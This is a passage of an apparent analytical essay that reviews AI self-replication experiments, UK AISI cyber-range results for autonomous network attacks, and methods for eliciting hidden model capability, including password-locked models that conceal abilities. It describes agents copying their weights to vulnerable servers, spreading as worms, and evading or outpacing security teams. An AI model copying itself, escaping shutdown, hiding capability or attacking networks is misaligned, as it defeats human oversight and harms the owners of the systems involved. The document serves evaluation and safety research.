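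Air and colleagues also say that the small Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, because both scored 33%. The equal scores don't establish that the two models are equally capable, because they ran in different harnesses. The Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent to avoid running out of working memory, while the GPT and Claude agents did everything themselves. Qwen3.5-122B lost more runs at this handover than at any other step. It gained administrator rights in 30 runs, but a second agent started in only 15 of them. With a better handover, it might have scored higher.

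The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies, starting each round from a saved version of a machine that an agent had taken over. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. If the rounds are independent, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all three about one time in a thousand. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, after a single instruction. The researchers had prepared a vulnerable GPU server for each step and set up every machine so that the agent would reach the next one.

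### Which claims survive

Air and colleagues describe two threat models. In one, a person deliberately releases an agent that copies itself. In the other, an agent does so on its own initiative. The help in the Fudan and Palisade tests defeats some claims about each but leaves narrower ones standing:

| Help | Claim it defeats | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A valid login (Fudan) | An agent can gain access to a new machine by itself | An agent can copy itself to a machine if someone gives it access |
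| Weights the agent can read | A company's closed model can get its own weights out of guarded servers | An agent can copy a model that anyone can download |
| A known address and a simple, planted flaw (Palisade) | An agent can find and break into typical servers | An agent can break into a badly secured server that someone points out |
| A target with suitable GPUs | An agent can spread to most computers on the internet | An agent can spread to suitable servers if it can find them and get in |
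| No defenders | An agent can spread through a network that people are monitoring | An agent can spread through a network that nobody is watching |
| An explicit instruction | An agent would copy itself unprompted | An agent could copy itself for someone who asked it to |

Basic software on the target matters less, because the Fudan agent could install some of what was missing and Palisade's agents installed the software that runs the model.

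It also matters whether the agent needs the help once or for every copy. Someone who releases an agent on purpose can supply the instruction, harness and weights at the start, and each copy can pass them on to the next. But each new copy needs another login or the address of another vulnerable server. A criminal with a few stolen logins could start a chain of copies, but it would end when the logins ran out unless the agent could get more by itself. The missing steps therefore matter even when a human attacker is helping.

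Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, made a broader claim to *The Guardian*. He said we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could extract its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. This forecast depends on agents being able to extract weights from a guarded server and find their own targets, and Palisade's test required neither.

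### The experts' objections

Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agents had performed a series of fairly standard break-in steps. The researchers had also aimed them at deliberately vulnerable systems, according to the article. Air and colleagues largely concede this, and describe their main contribution as the copying that follows a break-in rather than the break-in itself.

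The experts also expected a security team to notice the transfer. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which would stand out on many company networks. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies routinely move files of this size. They add that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. Organisations with suitable GPUs are also the ones most likely to move large models, which supports the first point. But nobody was monitoring the test network, so the test doesn't show whether a security team would notice.

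The third objection is that suitable hardware is scarce. Air and colleagues agree that few servers on the internet have the right GPUs, and they think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that an agent can reach and break into. In their tests, when Qwen3.5-122B also had to launch the next attack without the researchers' help, it produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, each copy would need an average of 16 suitable targets to produce one successor.

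### Does the upward trend matter?

Air and colleagues argue that the trend matters more than the current limits. The success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% to 33% in seven months. Antoine Casanova-Mazet dismissed the agent in Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached", but he also said the trajectory was the new part.

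The rise in success rates is good evidence that the models improved, because the help stayed the same. The Claude and GPT models all attacked the same website and copied the same weights, so the planted flaw cannot explain why later models did better. Refusals don't explain it either, because even if all 46 of GPT-5.4's refusals count as failures, its success rate is 15%, compared with zero for GPT-5.

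The results for each stage, unlike the overall rates, show which skills improved. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained administrator's rights in every run they didn't refuse. The break-in was too easy even for the oldest Claude model tested, so the test couldn't have measured later improvement in hacking. All the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came from getting better at copying and starting the new model.

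Roughly two-thirds of the jump in success rate from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 came from getting a newly started model to answer requests. Opus 4.5 started the new model in 26 runs but got it to answer in only six, while Opus 4.6 started it in 34 runs and got an answer in 29. If Opus 4.5 had been as reliable as Opus 4.6 at this step, its success rate would have been about 60% instead of 16%.

A replicating agent needs this skill, so the progress is relevant to the threat. But the trend doesn't show progress on the steps the researchers did for the agent, such as finding a suitable server and avoiding detection. Models may be improving at those too, but that needs separate evidence. If an agent can't find a vulnerable server with the right GPUs, its success rate after finding one doesn't matter. When the amount of help is fixed, a trend measures progress only on the steps left to the agent, and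 only until those steps become too easy to distinguish one model from the next.

### A larger network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues left more of the search to the agent. They built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They gave the machines common security flaws but didn't tell the agent which machine had which flaw. The agent used a freely available model that runs on a single GPU and started on a machine already connected to the network.

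In 15 seven-day runs, the agent took control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The agent also read public security notices during the run and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

Many machines on the network could not run the model, so copies on them had to use the model on a GPU machine that the agent had already taken over. This arrangement makes spreading much easier because most targets no longer need expensive hardware. But a copy that relies on it would stop working if it lost contact with every GPU machine, so it is not separate in the Fudan sense. The average of 20.4 is therefore the number of machines the worm had spread to, not the number of complete, independent copies.

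The agent also had a much more specialised harness than the one in Palisade's test. The harness divided the attack into phases, combined several calls to the model for each decision, stored what the agent had found, and supplied hacking advice when relevant. Guan and colleagues argue that small models mostly lack knowledge rather than the ability to reason, and that the harness makes up for this. As with Incalmo, this is evidence of what a skilled group could do, not of what the small model could do with only a command line. The group would have to build the harness only once, because each copy of the agent can include it.

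The researchers gave the worm no tools for hiding, to make their work less useful to criminals. The test therefore doesn't measure how far such a worm would get before a security team noticed it.

### Cheap devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for Anthropic whether replication needs expensive hardware. An agent built on a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. People, not an agent, had divided that model among the boxes, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

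In the main replication test, an agent had to spread a model across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The agent, which used the freely available model GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the machines had an open connection that required no login. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it.

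Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication or hacking, and that the researchers had engineered them to succeed. He is right about the first two points if self-replication means what it did in the Fudan studies, because GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model rather than itself, and it didn't have to get past a login. The open connection is plausible, though. 华尔街见闻 cites a criminal network called Kimwolf that had infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers.

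The test provides better evidence about installing models on unfamiliar devices. 华尔街见闻 reports that debugging notes passed from one generation to the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. If the earlier copies wrote those notes, they are part of the system's ability rather than help from the researchers.

Zhou and Freeman expect models with under 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. This is another argument from a trend, and it concerns the same part of the set-up as Kurtzer's first objection. A model that small could direct the copying from the infected devices, whereas GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, and switching that server off would stop the spread. The smaller model would still need to find devices as open as the ones in the test.

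## What does breaking into a network without defenders show?

Nobody was defending the networks in the Palisade and worm experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs the best-known tests of whether an AI agent can attack a company on its own cyber ranges without defenders. In 2026, models completed ranges including The Last Ones and Zero Energy. Zero Energy removed much of the help that The Last Ones had given, but a mistake in its router restored some of it.

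### How AISI builds a range

The AI Security Institute has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, first by questioning them in chat and later by giving them "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent exploits a weakness to find a hidden string. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these challenges test skills in isolation, while an attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines, and a mistake at one step can block the rest.

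To test whole attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a planted route through it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. It has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works. AISI divided the route into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, to see how far failed attempts got. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps.

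The agent used a simple harness in which the model alternated between reasoning and running commands. It worked from Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many attack tools, and AISI added some more specialised ones. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

The tools are a minor form of help, since most attackers could download similar ones. The planted route probably matters more. It guarantees that the task is possible and that each step leads to another weakness the agent can exploit. In a real company, an attacker may spend days on a promising machine that leads nowhere.

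### Mythos Preview on The Last Ones

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts covered all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from its three complete attacks, although it was still making progress in the failed attempts when it reached the token limit.

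Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, another AISI range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later testing, Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

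In April, AISI made the fairly narrow claim that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had directed it to and given it access. AISI pointed out that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that the agent was not penalized for actions that would have triggered security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

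The help in The Last Ones doesn't undermine this claim, because the weak defences and the initial access are already part of it. The help would undermine a headline that AI can take over companies unaided, since that implies the agent can also get in by itself and stay ahead of a security team.

### Zero Energy

AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit its own path through a company network when nobody has planted one. AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

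The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks, and a forest is a group of accounts and machines managed separately from other groups. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run endpoint protection, which is software that watches for malicious activity and tries to block it.

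The agents started on a Kali Linux machine that could reach the network, but they had no login for the network. AISI told them to take control of the Windows systems in the research part by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can sometimes use in its place. It gave them no further guidance, turned off internet access, and disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.

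| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also contrasted the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, which doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

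How the agents succeeded is as informative as how often they did. AISI reports that they tested hypotheses about the protected services with experiments they designed, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The tools in Kali Linux alone therefore can't explain the result, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

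Failures are harder to interpret when no route through the network has been planted. If every model had failed, the reason might have been that no route existed. The two Astra models found one, so the task was possible and Sol's failures are evidence about Sol. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### The mistake in the router

AISI meant the agents to start outside the company's internal network and break into its externally accessible machines first. But it misconfigured the range's router, so the agents could send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. This let them reach protected services and domain controllers (the servers that check logins) directly from their own machine.

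AISI says that the models therefore effectively began from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the network. They didn't have to get past the outer machines, but they had no login details and still had to defeat the protections on the internal systems.

This invalidates the claim that the Astra models can break into such a network from the outside, because that would require the agent to take over the outer machines itself, and an attacker can't count on a company having the same router fault. The claim that the models can go from a foothold to control of the research systems still holds. So does a claim about a criminal group that uses the agent after getting in some other way, such as by tricking an employee or buying access from another criminal.

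Real companies misconfigure their routers too, and exploiting such a fault is part of an attacker's job, so the agents deserve credit for using it. However, the experts had reviewed a design in which the outer machines protected the internal ones, and the network the agents attacked lacked that protection. The result is weak evidence about a company that has built its network as designed. To extend it to companies in general, one would need to know how common such faults are.

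The agents' accidental foothold was harder to work from than a typical one in one way and easier in another. An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop normally gains that person's account, and the Astra models had no such account. But that attacker has to run tools on a company computer, where endpoint protection may detect them. The models could work from their own machine, with all their tools installed and no company software monitoring it.

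In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the same model succeeds far more often when it starts inside, breaking in is a real obstacle for it. If the success rates are similar, the router mistake probably mattered little.

### What repeated runs can and cannot correct

A success rate from ten or twelve runs is uncertain even if the range has no faults. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its first 10 runs on The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, about one in 40 sets of ten runs would have three or more successes, and if it were 65%, about one in 40 would have three or fewer.

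The test therefore gives only a rough idea of how reliable the model is. It also can't show that the later 6 successes in 10 were an improvement. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, two sets of ten runs with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. AISI's April claim doesn't depend on the exact rate, though, because a single complete attack shows that the model can sometimes do it.

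A perfect score leaves some uncertainty too. A model that succeeds with probability p in each run will succeed in all 12 with probability p^12, which is 2.5% when p is about 0.74. A true success rate of 74% is therefore still just compatible with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the lowest compatible rate is 72%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If an evaluator doesn't fully restore the network after each run, a later agent may be able to use access that an earlier one gained. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case at the research organisation RAND, in which one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress.

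More runs do not correct a fault that every run shares. Suppose that, with a correctly configured router, an agent would get past the outer machines in 40% of attempts and then always reach its goal. Its true success rate from outside would be 40%, but with the faulty router it would succeed every time. A thousand successful runs would raise the lower limit of the interval from 74% to 99.6%, but the estimate for an outside attack would still be wrong, because the interval covers only chance variation in the agent's behaviour on this range. More runs would also not correct for any other feature that stayed the same, such as the missing security team.

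All the runs also took place on one network, Zero Energy. If it had been picked at random from all hardened company networks, a success on it would be compatible with the agent being able to beat anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of them. Success on one range doesn't guarantee success on another: in April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones but got stuck in the ordinary computer network on Cooling Tower. AISI would learn more about how widely the Astra result applies by testing a few different networks than by doing many more runs on this one.

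### The two ranges compared

| Element | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Way through the network | Planted, in 32 steps | None planted |
| Starting point | Inside access assumed | Meant to be outside, but the router gave inside access |
| Goal | Steal data from a database | Recover an administrator's password hash |
| Attack tools | Kali Linux and specialised extras | Kali Linux |
| Defensive software | Largely absent | Endpoint protection, but some Windows protections off |
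| Security team | None | None |
| Best result | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

The most important help that AISI removed for Zero Energy was the planted route. The agents had to find their own way through, which is a large part of an attack. AISI also added much stronger security controls. These changes make Zero Energy better evidence about what agents could do against a well-run company, although AISI can't say exactly how much harder it is than The Last Ones.

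AISI kept some help for practical reasons. It turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory. Attackers often use stolen secrets to move through Windows networks, so turning it off could have removed a serious obstacle. If the logs show that the agents never took secrets in this way, turning it off made no difference.

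The computers were also missing recent security updates, since AISI used a set of patches from before September 2026 and tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An attacker might have been able to use flaws that Microsoft and others had already fixed. This is realistic for the many companies that are slow to install updates, but it weakens any claim about companies that install them promptly. The agents had no internet access, so unlike a real attacker, they couldn't look up recent flaws.

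Other differences could make the test either easier or harder than a real attack. The simulated company is smaller than most real ones, which gives an attacker fewer machines to search but also fewer chances to find a weak one. It has no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems. Most organisations rely partly on cloud services to manage accounts and security, but the simulated company keeps everything on its own premises, so the test can't show how the models would handle those services.

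As in AISI's other cyber tests, the safeguards were disabled, so the result applies only to the model itself. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

### "A floor, not a ceiling"

According to Thesis9, AISI says its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". It expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might do better with their help than the agent does alone.

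This makes sense as a statement about the models, because they did at least this well with one set-up and might do better with a better one. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy could hardly be higher, so any further improvement would have to be faster or cheaper attacks, or success on harder networks.

But the result is not a minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies, because no one on the range was trying to stop the agent, and a better harness cannot make up for that. If a competent security team defended the same network, the success rate could be much lower than 12 out of 12. The models might do as well as on Zero Energy, and more quickly, against a neglected network full of old software.

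Calling the range "hardened" doesn't establish how difficult it was to attack, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Yet Irregular had found that the same model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two organisations tested different systems, and a network with strong controls can still have weak points that a fully hardened one would not have. The distinction matters because AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which refers to hardened targets.

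### How a security team would change the task

An attacker facing a security team has to avoid detection and, if noticed, keep going while the team disconnects machines, changes passwords and closes the attacker's route. An agent on an undefended range can try one approach after another without having to do either. Zero Energy's endpoint protection might block a program, but no one investigated where it had come from.

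A success rate on an undefended range can't simply be carried over to a defended network, because even a small chance of detection at each step can add up over a long attack. Suppose a security team has the same independent chance of noticing each step, and noticing one is enough to end the attack. If that chance is 1%, a 32-step attack will go undetected about 72% of the time. If it is 10%, the attack will go undetected about 3% of the time. The real effect would depend on the agent, which could act more carefully, and on the team, which might notice something and still fail to stop it.

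A fast agent might finish its attack before a slow security team noticed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, far less than the ten days that Air and colleagues gave as a typical company's detection time. But human intruders usually try to stay hidden, while the agents on Zero Energy had no reason to be quiet, so their attacks might be noticed sooner than a careful one that lasts for weeks.

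Irregular's separate tests of individual skills suggest that stealth doesn't automatically improve with other hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's network attack simulations, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on tasks that tested evasion they scored 52% and 51%. AISI tested the same two models on Zero Energy, where Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol always failed. Irregular's results don't suggest that Astra's advantage there came from a better ability to avoid detection.

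### Ranges with defences

Some ranges do include defences that react. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines. In some of them, the agent faces antivirus software, a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour, or honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them).

Liu and colleagues tested six systems. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through an internal network, and 46.3% when given more concrete hints. Some agents altered their attack code until it got past the defences on a machine. But agents also triggered the honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have followed up. Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

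The success rates cover defended and undefended networks together, so they don't show how much the defences reduced success. GPT-5.5 is also older than the Astra models. The behaviour is more informative than the percentages. It shows that an agent can get past an automated defence and still give itself away, which fits Irregular's middling scores for evasion. To measure the effect of the defences, an evaluator would need to run the same agent on the same network with and without them.

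AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It expected undefended ranges to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and the two Astra models' perfect scores on Zero Energy support this prediction. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests are much more complicated and expensive, and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

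Real security teams vary a great deal. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human experts from the US cybersecurity agency attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure. They gained extensive control of both networks, but only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. An agent tested against the other team would have looked very good at avoiding detection. Evaluators who add defenders to a range therefore need to say how good those defenders are, or readers won't know whether an agent went unnoticed because it was skilled or because the team was inattentive.

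## When does too little help make a result misleading?

Too little help can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the harness in the invented web-server test cuts off any output longer than one page. The scan of the server runs to two pages, and the version number of the login component is on the second, so the agent never sees it and fails. A criminal using the same model would notice the missing lines, change a setting and try again. The harness caused the failure, but a reader might conclude that the model can't break into servers. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, which means testing a model with a set-up so weak that the score understates what the model can do.

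### What an attacker can add

METR's March 2024 guidelines for drawing out a model's full abilities give three reasons not to test a model exactly as it comes. People may modify the model, for instance if its developer releases the weights or someone steals them. Even if the weights are secure, many users will try many prompts and tools, and an evaluator can't easily predict how well the best of them will work. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. An evaluator who works hard to get a good result is more likely to uncover this.

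A bare test still suits some claims, such as those about what a casual user gets from a product on the first try. But when the claim is about capability, OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" because the score doesn't measure what the claim describes.

### METR's rules for repairing failures

METR's procedure uses two sets of tasks. The evaluator improves the agent on a development set, then scores it on a test set. At both stages, the evaluator reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds:

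| Failure | Example | What the evaluator does on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Repairs the fault and reruns the task, patches it and continues, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Normally leaves it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
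| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on the development set and accepts what remains |

METR lets evaluators count a failed run as a success, mainly when the failure is spurious and has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability. An attacker could remove such a failure with a little training or a bug fix, and would only need to do so once because the same fix would work on almost any task. Evaluators may also disregard other failures if they decided to do so while working on the development set. The rule can overstate what a model can do, but an evaluator trying to rule out a danger can accept that error more easily than an understatement. Rerunning the task is still better evidence, because a run in which the model refuses at the first step doesn't show whether it could complete the other steps.

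The guidelines also separate repairs from help with the task. METR counts a failure as spurious if the agent didn't know the date or how its tools work, because one piece of text in every prompt would fix it. METR counts a failure as real if the agent lacked a hint that only one task requires, and as a tradeoff if a browsing tool can't display one particular web page. Writing special code for that page would fix the apparent bug, but it would also fit the harness to the test.

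METR proposed several checks on the evaluator too. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has fitted the agent to the development tasks. An outsider can read the failed runs and check how the evaluator sorted them. Evaluators can also try the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They then see whether they can recover the ability without the password.

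METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether failures fall into these three groups.

### Failures that the test caused

In some studies of agents' logs, tool errors caused half or more of the failures, which supports METR's view that faults in a test can greatly lower scores. Current models may make fewer such errors, but they can't use software that is missing. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, raised performance on a cyber test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

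Kirgis and colleagues also examined a test in which agents handle requests from an airline's customers. An agent got credit for a task only if it succeeded in all five attempts. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the expected answer broke the policy the agent had to follow. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that the agents got credit for only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks almost doubled the score. The increase doesn't show that the agents would have solved 40% of the faulty tasks if someone had repaired them. Counting every failure on those tasks as a success would have raised the average to 70%. The choice of remedy can therefore change a score more than the choice of model, and only repairing the tasks and rerunning them would show what the agents could do.

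### What better agents gained

METR also measured how much a better agent could raise a model's score, using 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, research and reasoning. With a simple harness, the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, scored 5%. The June 2023 version, which had that training, scored 30%. METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

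METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well as an agent, though METR had tried only some of the possible techniques and lacked full access to the model. It also found that two freely available harnesses did noticeably worse than its own simple one, so a poorly chosen harness could lower measured performance by more than METR's techniques raised it.

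That conclusion looks too cautious for newer models. On CORE-Bench, changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. Token budgets also matter more now. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have made little difference in 2024.

### What larger budgets reveal

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Many earlier models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

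A large budget is useful only if the harness can handle a long run, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary when the text gets too long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used compaction whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which shows that leaving it out can lower a score even when the budget is large.

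AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, measured how performance changes as the budget grows. The table combines its results with those from the other three sources:

| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber range | 10 million | 100 million | Up to 59% better |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 10 million | 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved for the first time |
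| Cyber time horizon of the best models | 2.5 million | 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points higher |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points higher |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points higher |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points higher |

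The time horizon here is for an 80% success rate. The 14-hour figure probably relies on extrapolation, because UK AISI said in May that the longest task in this group was 12 hours long. But some abilities clearly don't show up in tests with small budgets. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

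Small token budgets can also hide progress. AISI found that newer models usually gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Extra tokens do not help on every test, as HealthBench shows. AISI suggests that they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is small because evaluators already give agents large budgets on that test. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

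Ordinary criminals could afford these budgets. In the March study, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10, and none cost more than $60. Evaluators pay much more in total because they have to repeat many tasks several times. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each gain cost about twice as much as the one before.

### Longer attempts or more attempts

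An attacker can use a large token budget for one long attempt or many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. With those 50 million tokens, an attacker could instead make 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time.

But a 5% average could also mean that the model solves the same one task in 20 every time and never solves the others. Retrying would then add nothing, though longer attempts might help. An evaluator has to look at the results for each task to tell which is true.

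Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success. On difficult tasks, this cost fell as the budget grew, because more attempts succeeded, then rose because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a claim about criminals who attack many similar targets for profit. A government that wants to get into one particular network might pay far more, so an evaluator who stopped at that budget could miss what the government could do.

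METR (2026) suggests that a single score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that evaluators otherwise need a measure that accounts for spending. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* similarly proposes plotting performance against the computing power used.

### When a cheap test is enough

Not every test needs a large budget. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that weak elicitation is fine as long as the developer runs the full test properly by the time a model becomes dangerous. This is reasonable if the weak test leaves a wide enough safety margin. For current cyber models, it would have to be very wide, because a larger budget alone can extend their time horizon about sevenfold.

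Tests with small token budgets are better suited to comparing models than to predicting which new tasks they can solve. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) reports that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, while the full test used 50 million tokens per run. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict from limited data, and those tasks matter most to someone looking for a new danger.

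### Telling the agent whether it was right

Retries help an agent more if someone tells it when it has failed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested this by letting models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, the evaluator either told the model whether the answer was correct or confirmed only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it.

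Whether this feedback is elicitation or assistance depends on the task. An agent attacking a server can usually see whether it got in, so an evaluator who reports success adds little. Someone who asks a model an unsolved research question has no similar way to tell whether the answer is right. Recognising the right answer is part of that task, so an evaluator who reports success would be doing that part for the model.

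Even without feedback, the scoring helped the models, because one correct answer among many earned full credit. A real user would have to know which answer to trust. When only the first or last answer counted, success rates fell on most of the tests.

### When elicitation sets a limit on risk

A score that is still rising shows only a lower limit on what a model can do, but a developer needs an upper limit to call the model safe. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, when testing can establish that upper limit depends on whether the danger comes from people or from the model.

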